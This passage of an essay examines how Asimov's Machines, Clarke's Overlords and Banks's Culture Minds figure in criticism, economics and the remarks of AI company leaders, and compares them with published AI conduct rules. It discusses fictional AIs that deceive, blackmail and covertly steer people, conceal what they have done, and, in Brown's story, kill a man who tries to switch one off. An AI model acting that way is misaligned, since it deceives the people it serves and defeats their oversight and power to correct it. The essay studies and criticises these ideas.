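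Critics of the Laws have spread them too. An article from Brookings, a policy institute in Washington, objects that the military wants robots that can kill, that won't take orders from just anyone and that don't care about their own existence, the reverse of each Law. It argues that the ethics of the people behind the machines matter more. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used another Asimov story, "The Bicentennial Man", in which a robot seeks recognition as a human being, as the starting point for a 2008 paper on machine ethics. She argued that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, and that designers should first build machines that advise people on ethical questions instead of acting on their own. Asimov's Machines are a problem for that proposal because officially they only give advice.

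Influence on robot builders is harder to establish. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes a claim that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, owed his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was 25 when the book came out. He may have read some of the stories in magazines during the 1940s, but "The Evitable Conflict", the story about the Machines, did not appear until 1950, too late to have inspired him as a teenager.

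### Roger Clarke's reading of the Machines

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems consultant, wrote the article in two parts for the engineering magazine *Computer*. He treated Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment on whether a set of rules could reliably control machines, and concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov started with. He drew on "The Evitable Conflict" in four places.

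The First Law, read strictly, forbids a robot to injure anyone, but in the story a Machine may do a person minimal harm if that saves a greater number. It therefore has to estimate and compare harms. Clarke pointed out that the probabilities used in such comparisons are mostly subjective judgements by the human or robot estimating them.

Clarke also quoted Byerley's line in the story that the Machines have the good of humanity at heart, and took it as an early form of the "Zeroth Law" that Asimov spelled out in 1985. Under that law, a robot may not harm humanity, and may harm individuals to prevent such harm. Clarke thought this would make robots more paternalistic. A human character in Asimov's 1985 novel asks how a robot could point to humanity or see an injury to it, as it can with a person. Clarke added that estimating risks to whole populations is much harder than estimating risks to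 one individual. The Zeroth Law therefore gives a machine the most freedom to overrule people on questions about humanity as a whole, where its information is least reliable.

Clarke used the story again when he discussed robots that deceive people to protect them. He wrote that the Machines make deliberate errors so that humans will think them fallible and believe that people still have a part to play. This is gentler than Asimov's story, in which Calvin thinks the errors remove the Machines' opponents from their jobs. She also thinks that learning who is in charge might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Clarke seems to have merged her two explanations, and his version leaves out the job losses.

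Clarke did see how a rule against harm can lead to concealment. In Asimov's later novels, a robot can read and alter minds. Clarke reasoned that learning of this would alarm people, that alarm is a kind of harm, and that the Laws would therefore allow the robot to make anyone who found out forget it. By the same reasoning, a guardian AI could hide from the people it guards whenever knowing about it would upset them, and it would have more reason to hide the more it had done that they would object to.

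Clarke last draws on the story for Calvin's admission that people can no longer understand their own creations and have lost detailed control over them. He noted that Asimov's robots eventually apply the word "human" to themselves, so that they could take over without using force. He didn't think this had to happen, but he wanted any machine with built-in values to leave people some way to change them, and he stressed that in a democracy even the most senior authority answers to someone who can overrule it. Asimov's Machines meet neither condition. According to Scopus, 78 later publications cite the second part of Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, and a later collection on machine ethics reprinted the article.

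### The Machines as economic planners

Since the 1920s, economists have argued about whether a central planner could run an economy as well as markets do. Asimov's Machines are relevant to this debate because they are central planners with all the computing power they need. AIER, an American free-market institute, published an essay that considers whether AI could make the Machines real and concludes that it could not. The Independent Institute also published the essay, under the title *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*

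The main argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who published it in 1945, five years before Asimov's story. Someone who buys a bottle of water for $2 on a hot day shows that it is worth at least $2 to her. Nobody had that information before she bought it, and even she doesn't know how much more she would have paid. A planner could copy the market's prices once, but it would then have replaced the free exchanges that produce new information, so its plans would go out of date.

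The essay also argues that people would not leave the Machines alone. Programmers would have to settle questions such as how to value a life, and politicians would press for changes to suit their districts. A steel company is unlikely to accept cheap imports just because a computer finds them best for everyone. Machines that escaped human control would be safe from this meddling, but they might pursue interests of their own. Asimov's Machines avoid both dangers only because he made the First Law unbreakable.

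The argument about information is strong but not conclusive. In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy with unlimited computing power, Parson (2020) recounts the economist Oskar Lange's reply to critics of planning. Lange argued that a planner could set prices, see where shortages and surpluses appear, and adjust by trial and error, much as a market does. Parson, a law professor, saw a deeper problem with any planner that tells managers how much to make. Managers have interests of their own, and he argued that no amount of computing would remove them.

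The Machines are planners of this type. They allow for a disobedient executive by adjusting his orders. If he makes a tenth less steel than ordered, the Machine raises the order by a ninth. But if he learns of the adjustment, he can start making a fifth less, and the Machine then has to raise the order by a quarter. If he keeps changing his behaviour, each correction will be out of date. Compensation works best on people who don't know about it, so the Machines have a practical reason for secrecy as well as the kindly one Calvin suggests.

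Parson preferred a version of Max that lets markets work and then adjusts their prices, for example by charging more for fossil fuels to cover the damage they do. Buyers could at least see the higher prices. He worried instead about people hiding their influence over Max. Anyone who could tilt its goals even slightly would gain enormous power, and its reputation as a neutral machine might conceal this.

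Parson mentions Asimov for the Laws, which he uses as shorthand for what AI safety researchers are trying to achieve. He reports that writers on automated planning who draw on fiction turn most often to Banks's Culture or Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars novels. In a note on novels, he praises Charles Stross's *Accelerando* for its illuminating detail and gives the Culture as the utopian example. The note omits Asimov's Machines, which would seem the obvious precedent.

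The AIER essay does name the Machines but doesn't mention that they secretly deceive people. It accuses Asimov of leaving out human incentives, although the plot depends on ambitious men who disobey the Machines out of resentment. Someone who knew the story only from this essay would think of the Machines as unquestioned planners.

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, the literary critic Canavan (2015) pays more attention to what the Machines hide. Canavan reads them as a picture of the market, which also produces results that nobody chose or can overrule. In Asimov's story, capitalism and communism have grown into nearly the same system, and Canavan thinks such god-like computers can represent Soviet planning or the free market equally well. But the comparison misses that the Machines, unlike a market, have minds that know what they are doing and decide not to tell, so they could confess.

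Canavan also saw a problem in the Machines' priorities. They protect themselves in order to protect humanity, and protect humanity in order to protect individual people. He suggested calling this the "Negative One Law", because it puts the Machines' survival ahead of everything else. He read the curl of smoke at the end of Asimov's story as a question mark addressed to the reader. He found that most later science fiction writers shared Byerley's reaction, "How horrible!" In Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect every computer in the galaxy and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is, and kills the man who runs to switch it off.

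A Deseret News magazine article (2026) about Asimov and AI opens with the Machines and their puzzling faults. It is one of four non-fiction works on record that discuss the Machines, along with Clarke, Canavan and the AIER essay, over a span of 33 years. A wider search would no doubt find others, but far less has been written about the Machines than about the Laws, and only Clarke's work was written for people who design such systems. The story is also number 659 of the more than seven hundred works listed as sources for *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of robot behaviour drawn from science fiction, but a place in that list does not count as a discussion of hidden control.

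### Childhood's End as a pattern for transcendence

The plot of Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* fits the Singularity better than anything in Asimov. Superior guardians called the Overlords keep the peace until the children merge into a single mind, and humanity ends without losing a war. According to a 2013 review in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* series, the Overlords' power and "apparent altruism" together prevent any effective opposition. The Overlords also halt serious research into psychic powers, which their leader on Earth, Karellen, says could have ended in disaster. Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to restrict dangerous technology in much the same way.

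*Childhood's End* differs from most writing about the Singularity because the Overlords, though far more intelligent than humans, cannot join the Overmind. They oversee the children's transformation without sharing in it, whereas for Vinge the superhuman intelligence is itself what comes next. Comparing AI to the Overlords therefore makes it a guardian that stays outside the change, while comparing it to the children makes it a successor, the role implied by Elon Musk's worry that humanity is only a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence.

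One futurist clearly cites the novel. George Dyson, a historian of technology, titled a 2019 essay on the internet *Childhood's End*. He argued that people are fooling themselves when they still imagine that some person or algorithm is in control behind the scenes. At the end, he compared the conveniences that the Overlords bring with the ones that internet companies now provide, and warned that Clarke's story does not end well. The comparison illustrates a view he had already argued for without it. A closer search of long books by other futurists might find others who cite the novel.

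The other links between Vinge and *Childhood's End* are only resemblances. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that the coming era was too different "to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". Clarke's narrator similarly finds neither optimism nor pessimism adequate to humanity's fate. But Vinge may have taken the idea of merging minds from other works in his list of sources, such as Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which engineered cells become intelligent and absorb their human hosts, and Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, a novel about minds that join on a cosmic scale. Clarke greatly admired Stapledon, so his ideas may resemble Vinge's because both had read Stapledon.

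The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote hopefully about machines surpassing humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected intelligent machines to replace humanity and welcomed them as its offspring. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) ends its history of the universe with intelligence spreading through all matter and energy, much like the Overmind in *Childhood's End*. But both books predict that people will be able to copy their minds into computers and go on living, so readers could hope to be part of that future.

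Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, explained these hopes without relying on Clarke. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he argued that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the promises of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world and a failing body, expect a perfect world to replace this one soon, and hope to enter it in a new form, which for the AI writers is a machine or a simulation. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick (2012), who called the Singularity "the Spike", suggested it might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both", Parousia being the Greek word for Christ's return.

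If Geraci is right, a futurist could draw something like *Childhood's End* from the Book of Revelation. Clarke clearly knew the same tradition, since he gave his aliens horns and tails. The novel's ending does not fit Geraci's pattern, though. Religious believers and Kurzweil's readers both expect to live in the new world, but none of Clarke's adults enters it, and the children who do are no longer separate people.

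This may be why critics disagree about whether the ending is a promise or a loss. Huntington found Clarke's idea of progress in it, while Candelaria dwelt on the children's empty faces. EBSCO's study guide describes the children as transcending into a new state of existence. In *Clarke's Utopian Vision*, a critic who had always found Clarke's *2001* optimistic called this novel "sombre and lugubrious at best". In *Wow! Wait, What?*, Walton (2012) remembered her astonishment on first reading the book at twelve and called it "deeply influential". That reputation doesn't show that any particular futurist took an argument from the novel.

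Vinge worried about a smaller version of the same problem. A mind that lives forever has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it would have with "the soul that it was originally". That mind would at least have begun as the same person, whereas Clarke's adults have no such link with what their children become, and the children show no interest in them. The adults had trusted the Overlords for a century because life was good, but Karellen had known from the start that the future he was protecting did not include them.

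## What technology founders and laboratory heads say about the Culture

Several heads of technology companies speak of the Culture as something to aim for, usually in a sentence or two, while few futurists have said the same of Clarke's Overlords or Asimov's Machines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason at the end of a 14,000-word essay about the good AI could do. He drew on *The Player of Games*, a novel in which a machine on the side of good blackmails a man without ever revealing its role to him.

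### Elon Musk's names and forecasts

In 2015 Elon Musk named a SpaceX landing platform *Of Course I Still Love You*, and he named a second one *Just Read the Instructions*. Both are spaceships in *The Player of Games*, and the names were a tribute to Banks, who had died two years earlier. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, mentions recognising both names when he reread the novel. The names show little more than that Musk enjoyed the book.

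By 2017 Musk was using another Culture term, "neural lace", for the implant his new company Neuralink hoped to build, which would let people control computers by thinking. The Daily Critic (2017) traced the term to Banks's novels, where people receive the device when they are young. It also noted that scientists had been experimenting with such implants for years, so Musk took only the name from Banks.

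Musk's reason for wanting the implant fits badly with the novels. At a conference in 2016 he said that people living beside far more intelligent machines would end up like house cats, and he suggested a neural lace as a way of keeping up. Banks's humans are already in roughly that position ("passengers, pets and parasites"), although anyone in the Culture who wants a neural lace can have one. The lace brings nobody close to the level of a Mind. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a Culture ship gives one to an enslaved woman from another society without her knowledge or consent. She has good reason to be grateful, because it preserves her mind when her owner murders her.

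Musk's best-known statement dates from June 2018, when he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" on Twitter. Carroll, in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, recalls that Stuart Kelly responded in The Guardian by asking whether Musk had read any of the books. Gillis (2018), in *Is Elon Musk an Anarchist?*, pointed out that Musk was in a labour dispute at the time. In the same series of posts, Musk wrote that "Socialism vs capitalism is not even the right question" and that monopoly was the thing to avoid. When Time made him Person of the Year in 2021, he explained the label again, saying that he did not mean chaos, "but rather that you’re not under anyone’s thumb", according to Tangermann in *Elon Musk Says That Politically, He’s a “Utopian Anarchist”*.

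Musk's view matches about half of what Banks had in mind. *A Few Notes on the Culture* sums up the politics of life in space as "socialism within, anarchy without". No authority stands over the ships and habitats, which is the part Musk likes. Inside each one, people depend on one another to stay alive, and nobody owns the means of production. It is also unclear whether anyone controls the Culture's citizens. The Minds run nearly all the industry and the warships, which should worry anyone who judges a society by whether it avoids monopolies.

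Readers disagree about Musk's reading of the Culture novels. In Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don’t Understand Him* (2025), a blogger who has taught *The Player of Games* at least ten times says that fans often miss a novel's politics. In *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, a writer for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, tells one of Musk's critics that Musk and Jeff Bezos understand the books better than the critic does. Banks said, "I pretty much despise American libertarianism", though he allowed that he might have misunderstood it. This doesn't prove that Musk misread the books, because a reader can admire a fictional world and reject its author's politics.

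By 2025 Musk was using the novels to illustrate the future he predicted. At a US–Saudi investment forum that November, he recommended them to anyone who wanted a sense of a probable good future with AI, and remarked that money doesn't exist in them. He based the prediction on continued progress in AI and robots, which his companies sell, and not on the novels.

Musk had sounded gloomier earlier in 2025, when he returned to a worry he first posted in 2014, that humans may be only a "biological bootloader" for AI. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system, which then has no further use for it. The Culture's Minds do have a use for people, if only as company. Musk's hope that real machines would be similar rests on an argument he made when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, that a very curious AI would find humanity too interesting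 to destroy. Even if he is right, such an AI might keep people the way a naturalist keeps a reserve, and its curiosity would give it no reason to tell them the truth.

### Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Demis Hassabis

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for A Year of Books, his public reading club. He introduced it as a change of pace from social science, a story about an advanced civilisation with AI and a vibrant culture, but he drew no conclusion from it about real AI.

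Amazon announced in 2018 that it would adapt *Consider Phlebas* for television, and Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, called the Culture books "a huge personal favourite". The project ended in 2020 when Banks's estate decided not to go ahead, but Amazon began developing a new version in 2025. Bezos was promoting a series when he said this, and the novel was an odd choice for praising the Minds because its hero fights against the Culture.

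His remark is one of several that Boucher and McAvan (2026) collected in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. The two literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia argue that the novels help technology leaders justify their power. They also give the fullest list of statements by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In remarks they date to 2018 and 2023, Hassabis called the books "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at nearly any intellectual task). In 2020 he said the series showed how the universe would look "after humanity has built AI and co-exists with it".

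When Hassabis calls the Culture novels "formative", he makes a stronger claim than anything Musk, Zuckerberg or Bezos has said, because he is describing an effect on himself. The dates are consistent with this, since he was a child when the first novels came out and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. But he doesn't say how the books influenced him. They may have made him want to build AGI, which the four-step scale doesn't cover, since a story can give someone an ambition without giving them a concept or a premise.

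Hassabis's description of the series is also slightly wrong. In Banks's novels, several other humanlike species founded the Culture, and humanity on Earth did not build the Minds. In "The State of the Art", a novella set in 1977, a Culture ship secretly studies Earth and decides to leave it alone as a control group for the Culture's interventions elsewhere. The Culture can still serve as a picture of what people might one day build, but the novels do not show them building it or explain how the first Minds came to be kind.

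Hassabis seems to treat the question of how people should live after AGI as open. Reece (2026) quotes a July 2026 post in which he said that AGI might be only a few years away and that the world needed a framework to steer its development. Once the technical problems are solved, he wrote, people will still have to decide what economic models would help everyone thrive in "a post-scarcity world", which values to live by and where to find meaning. Banks had answers to all of these, from abolishing money to doing good works among neighbouring civilisations. Hassabis doesn't mention Banks or adopt his answers in that passage, which suggests that he doesn't treat the novels as a blueprint.

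### How the Culture recruits its player

Amodei's citation depends on plot details of *The Player of Games* more than any of these remarks do. Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of the Culture's finest players of board games, is bored. Special Circumstances asks whether he would go on a long journey, but refuses to explain unless he first agrees. While he hesitates, a drone, or sentient robot, called Mawhrin-Skel persuades him to cheat so that he can win a game more perfectly than anyone ever has. The attempt fails, but the drone has recorded him. It threatens to expose him unless he accepts the journey and asks Special Circumstances, which expelled the drone for its unstable personality, to take it back. The reviewer in HiLobrow's *SEMIOPUNK (22)* rightly writes that Special Circumstances "supposedly" expelled it.

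Gurgeh spends two years travelling to the Empire of Azad, a cruel and rigid society that chooses its officials and emperor through a game also called Azad. Flere-Imsaho, a fussy little drone that he doesn't take very seriously, goes with him. About 12,000 people enter the main tournament, playing on boards big enough to walk across. The game is so complex that a player's moves express a whole political outlook. Gurgeh keeps winning, although opponents gang up on him and one match carries a bet that the loser will be castrated. When his will to go on falters, Flere-Imsaho shows him the capital's slums and the torture that the elite watches in private, and he then plays with more purpose.

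Gurgeh reaches the final against the emperor on a planet where a wall of fire regularly sweeps round the land. The emperor sees that he is losing, has his men sabotage the castle's defences against the fire, and tries to kill Gurgeh. The drone Flere-Imsaho deflects a shot, which kills the emperor. Afterwards the drone tells Gurgeh that the Culture sent him to bring the empire down, and that the empire is collapsing without further help. It won't tell him whether the deflected shot was an accident. We learn in the novel's last lines that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, and that it was also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed Gurgeh. Gurgeh never learns that they were the same machine.

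The drone therefore lies to him at every important stage. It stages the temptation, invents the threat, and hides both the purpose of the journey and its own identity. What it shows him in the slums is true, but it times the visit to affect his play. The people of Azad know even less than he does. A defender can say that Gurgeh enjoyed the greatest match of his life, that the empire was monstrous, and that he would probably have stayed at home if the drone had simply asked. Those are good reasons, but a machine would also use them to justify never asking. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, reads the novel as a critique of how both empire and civilisation treat the individual, and the criticism of civilisation applies to the Culture.

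### What Amodei took from the novel

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes what the world might look like if powerful AI arrives and "everything goes right". He predicts that biology could make fifty to a hundred years' progress in five to ten. Near the end he briefly retells *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture, a society with principles "not unlike" Amodei's own, travels to a brutal empire and beats its emperor at a game where strategy reflects a player's philosophy. For Amodei, the story shows that the Culture's values win even in a contest designed by a ruthless society.

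daHIFI (2024), in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, picked out the passage in which Amodei gives his reason. He thinks the Culture's values are a winning strategy because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with, he writes, and they accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. Followed to their conclusion, they lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. Humanity was already heading there, "at least as a statistical tendency", and AI offers a chance to arrive sooner.

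His retelling leaves out Special Circumstances, the blackmail, the disguise and the plan to overthrow a government. This weakens the example in two ways. First, Gurgeh's values may not be why he wins the game. He is among the best players in a civilisation of trillions, he has prepared for two years with machines far more intelligent than he is, and by the end the tournament has changed how he thinks. His skill at games explains the victory about as well as his politics do. Second, his victory on the board does not bring down the empire by itself. The emperor turns to a gun when he loses, and the Culture prevails because it has secretly brought a better weapon. The Culture has both better values and overwhelming power, so the story doesn't show which of them defeated the empire.

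The other weakness is that the Culture violates autonomy, one of the values on Amodei's list, when it arranges a man's disgrace in order to recruit him. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei writes that many things cannot be done "without breaking laws, harming humans, or messing up society", and that an aligned AI, one that reliably acts on human values, would not want to do them. He also says he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people who refuse the benefits of AI. By those standards Flere-Imsaho is badly aligned, although it does its job perfectly and most readers are fond of it.

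In Amodei's defence, he praised the Culture's values and said nothing in favour of its secret service. His reason also doesn't depend on the novel, since people can use history to argue about whether cooperation accumulates. The citation is therefore mostly an illustration, the second step of the scale. The phrase "winning strategy" moves it somewhat towards the fourth, because only the novel has a game for the values to win. His other support here is a "well-known post" by the blogger Scott Alexander, which is a fable, so two of the examples behind a claim about the direction of history are stories whose writers chose the endings.

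The omission fits the kind of essay Amodei was writing. He announced that he would describe the upside, and one LessWrong commenter defended this as coherent, while another suspected him of choosing whatever would build "a positive narrative for AI". A MetaFilter commenter made the more practical objection that Amodei never makes clear who would pay for his future or what incentives they would have, and thought he had quietly assumed "fully automated luxury space communism". Banks stated that assumption outright. His characters can be fair and curious because nobody in the Culture needs money, whereas Amodei would have to reach something similar through companies that compete for customers.

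Amodei had also warned against this kind of borrowing. He tried to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, he explained, because it "smuggles in a bunch of cultural baggage and unstated assumptions" about which future is desirable. He had in mind uploaded minds and space travel. But a reader who doesn't know *The Player of Games* will learn from his ending that the Culture is admirable and won't learn that it lies to its own citizens for good causes. (In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about what science fiction might teach the AI models that train on it.)

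### Checking the quotations

Boucher and McAvan have done more than anyone to collect these statements, and later writers are likely to copy their mistakes. Their abstract calls Banks the "declared reading preference" of Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. But in the article itself they quote nothing by Altman about Banks. They write that commentators regularly associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture. Altman may well have read the novels, but the article includes no statement from him to support counting him among their declared admirers.

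They also write that Musk named two rockets after ships in *Excession*. The vessels are landing platforms, and their names come from *The Player of Games*. The confusion may come from Musk's family office, which is called Excession. They also get Banks's summary of the Culture's politics wrong. They cite the journalist Constance Grady, who quotes Banks as saying that the Culture is "socialist from the outside, anarchist from the inside", but his own essay has the socialism inside and the anarchy outside. Banks may have put it differently in conversation, but the version in his essay is the one he explained.

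Boucher and McAvan's account of Amodei departs further from its source. They have him saying that the Culture's values are a winning strategy "because it uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence" while massively speeding up the shift to democracy. The reason Amodei gives is the million small decisions. He brings in AI several sentences later, as a way of getting to the same place faster. This matters for the question of a guardian AI because Boucher and McAvan credit AI with what Amodei attributes to people's ordinary moral choices, and so make the passage sound like an endorsement of government by Minds.

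The rest of the essay doesn't support their version. In a passage that Losey quotes, Amodei says he sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will inherently favour democracy and peace, and that its usefulness for propaganda and surveillance seems worrying, so people would have to fight for that outcome. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain. He suggests that AI might favour democracy everywhere, but only if the democracies controlled the most powerful AI. This plan relies on force, as the Culture's does in Azad, but its targets would know who was pressing them and what was on offer.

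### Two objections to Amodei's future

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, argues on his blog Continuations that beneath its numbers and footnotes, Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" expresses "a deep longing for a submission to gods". He finds religious feeling in the essay's title, its reference to the Culture and its last lines, which describe the future as "a thing of transcendent beauty". For fun, he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom it most associated with the words "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ.

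The chatbot's reply shows only which words tend to occur together. Amodei took the title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. He had also written that he thought it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms", so Wenger is accusing him of something he had tried to avoid. Wenger makes a better point about the novels, which he recommends because Banks is subtle about how life under the Minds feels, a kind of paradise with a vague sense "of being played with by an opaque layer of higher intelligence". The Minds manipulate Gurgeh in this way in *The Player of Games*. Wenger concludes that people should not hurry to give up responsibility, because gods "may be impossible to get rid of" once someone has called them.

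Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, discussed the essay's economics in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on Windows on Theory. Amodei had suggested, with a great deal of uncertainty, that in one possible future economy AI systems would give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Barak thought this likened the machines to parents who provide for their children and decide when to reward or punish them, and that such a parent is "rather close to a benevolent dictator".

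Barak doesn't mention Banks, but the comparison is useful. In the Culture, unlike in Amodei's sketch, citizens get whatever they ask for without earning it, so the Minds have no wages to withhold. An AI that rewards only some behaviour steers everyone who wants the reward. Whether this is covert guidance depends on whether people can find out which behaviour the AI rewards.

Barak would rather spread the power out. He points out that Brautigan's poem inspired Californian computer hobbyists in the 1970s, who wanted to replace IBM's giant machines with small, cheap ones that ordinary people could own. AI systems are now getting larger and more expensive, and he worries that this will concentrate power in a few companies or in the AI itself. He wants nobody to have a monopoly on intelligence, and says that a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process, which applies to the Minds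 as much as to Claude. Yudkowsky's argument for the Sysop is the obvious reply, since if anyone can own a superintelligence, somebody may build an aggressive one. Barak accepts that the risks are real but thinks that pursuing perfect safety would fail and also take away people's liberty. He does not explain how dividing power among many owners would contain an aggressor. As an employee of Anthropic's main rival, he also has some interest in disagreeing with Amodei, though he says the views are his own.

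### Rules against manipulation

Anthropic, Amodei's company, doesn't allow its own AI, Claude, to behave like Flere-Imsaho. It trains Claude using a long statement of values that it calls a constitution, and it published a new version in January 2026. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or false impressions created out of true statements. Claude may change people's minds through evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting their weaknesses to get round their judgement. As a rough test, Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Gurgeh's recruitment would fail this test because it depended on secrecy.

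OpenAI sets out similar rules in its *Model Spec*, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. Its models must not lie to users or steer them towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by stressing some facts and leaving out others. The tour of the slums would be a hard case because the drone tells Gurgeh the truth about Azad, but it breaks the rule because the drone hides its agenda.

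Both companies permit some disguise. A business that builds a product on Claude or on OpenAI's models can give the AI another name and personality and ask it to keep its instructions confidential. The AI may decline to answer some questions, but it may not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. That rule would not have helped Gurgeh, who knew he was talking to a machine and was mistaken only about whose side it was on. For a guardian AI, then, rules against hidden aims matter more than rules about admitting to being an AI.

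Anthropic tells Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is asked to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether those involved act openly. Special Circumstances fails two of these tests when it topples Azad, because it hides its role and nobody in Azad can hold it to account. The empire would fail them too, so a real AI in the drone's position could claim to be removing an illegitimate ruler. To guard against that argument, Anthropic tells Claude to put human oversight of AI above nearly all its other values, even when its own ethical reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

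Anthropic describes its rule about oversight as suited to the present. It expects to give Claude more independence as people find better ways to tell whether they can trust it, so it leaves open whether machines like the Minds should ever govern. It does not limit its rules on deception in this way. Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, has treated manipulation as a separate danger since 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* now covers models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, a capability any Mind would have.

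The companies wrote all these rules to govern their models. A company could keep its chatbot honest while saying little about why it trained the chatbot to prefer some answers over others. Barak asks who would rule Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the AI or the company that owns the building. The rules against manipulation cover control by the AI much better than control by the company.

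## What AI researchers report about the fiction they read

Hardly anyone has asked the people who build AI systems about their favourite novels, though journalists often ask company heads. For *What AI researchers read* (2022), which they called a pilot study, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading.

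### Twenty interviews

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that literature played a part in six areas: what AI researchers studied, why they chose the career, how they formed a community, how they explained their work to outsiders, how they thought about ethics, and how they pictured the societies their work might create. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, gives examples of each, and Asimov and Banks both appear in them.

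One interviewee said that Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics, or, as Dillon puts it, "the real Susan Calvin". The stories gave the interviewee an ambition rather than an argument, much as the Culture novels did for Hassabis, who called them "formative". Calvin welcomes secret rule by the Machines, but she spends most of her career working out why robots misbehave, and a future roboticist is more likely to have admired that work.

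When the interviewees discussed where their research might take society, they mentioned Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and the lives and books of the Bloomsbury group, the writers and artists of early twentieth-century London, as a picture of life when people no longer have to work. Parson found that writers on automated planning also turn most often to Banks and Robinson. The Bloomsbury example suggests that people look to these models for a life of leisure. Money and servants left the group's members free to spend their days on art and conversation, as machines do for the Culture's citizens. A researcher can borrow that part of Banks's world without thinking about Special Circumstances.

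Dillon's categories don't show how much a novel contributed to anyone's reasoning. Someone who names the Culture as a possible future may be illustrating a hope (the second step of the scale) or may believe that rule by machines would turn out well because it does in the books (the fourth step).

One of Britain's major AI research centres has named communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them. In her case, the prompt to read the fiction came from working in AI. If a survey found that most AI researchers had read Banks, some of them might have done so to fit in with colleagues. Dillon thinks that shared reading helps hold the community together, but she worries that it may also keep people out, since the interviews suggest that the dominant stories are mainly by white Anglo-American men.

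Dillon corrects the common claim that Clarke invented the communications satellite in a story. He proposed it in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*. His fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space. Dillon's account doesn't mention the Overlords, the part of Clarke's work relevant to a guardian AI. She concludes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal, or at least less clear-cut than they seem.

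The interviewees also said fiction had a modest influence on their own research. One, who worked on network technology, said his team read William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* when it came out, and that it made them think about a cooler interface but didn't give them their ideas. Another, who worked on machines that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

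One interviewee, discussing the social stakes of AI, thought that *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Another found Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful for thinking about minds. An unsigned blog post about the study, *What Shapes Ethical AI Research?* (2022), reports that more than one researcher said dystopian fiction had put them off working on facial recognition or other technologies that invade privacy. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, fiction changed what somebody did, which the other examples don't show. It also suggests that the choice of book matters, since in Banks's novels the Minds watch everyone too and the citizens are mostly content with it.

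### What interviews can show

A sample of twenty people can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. People who agree to discuss their leisure reading with a professor of literature probably enjoy reading more than those who decline, and may be inclined to credit books with some influence. The roboticist who admired Asimov may also misremember, or may have read the stories because of an existing interest in robots.

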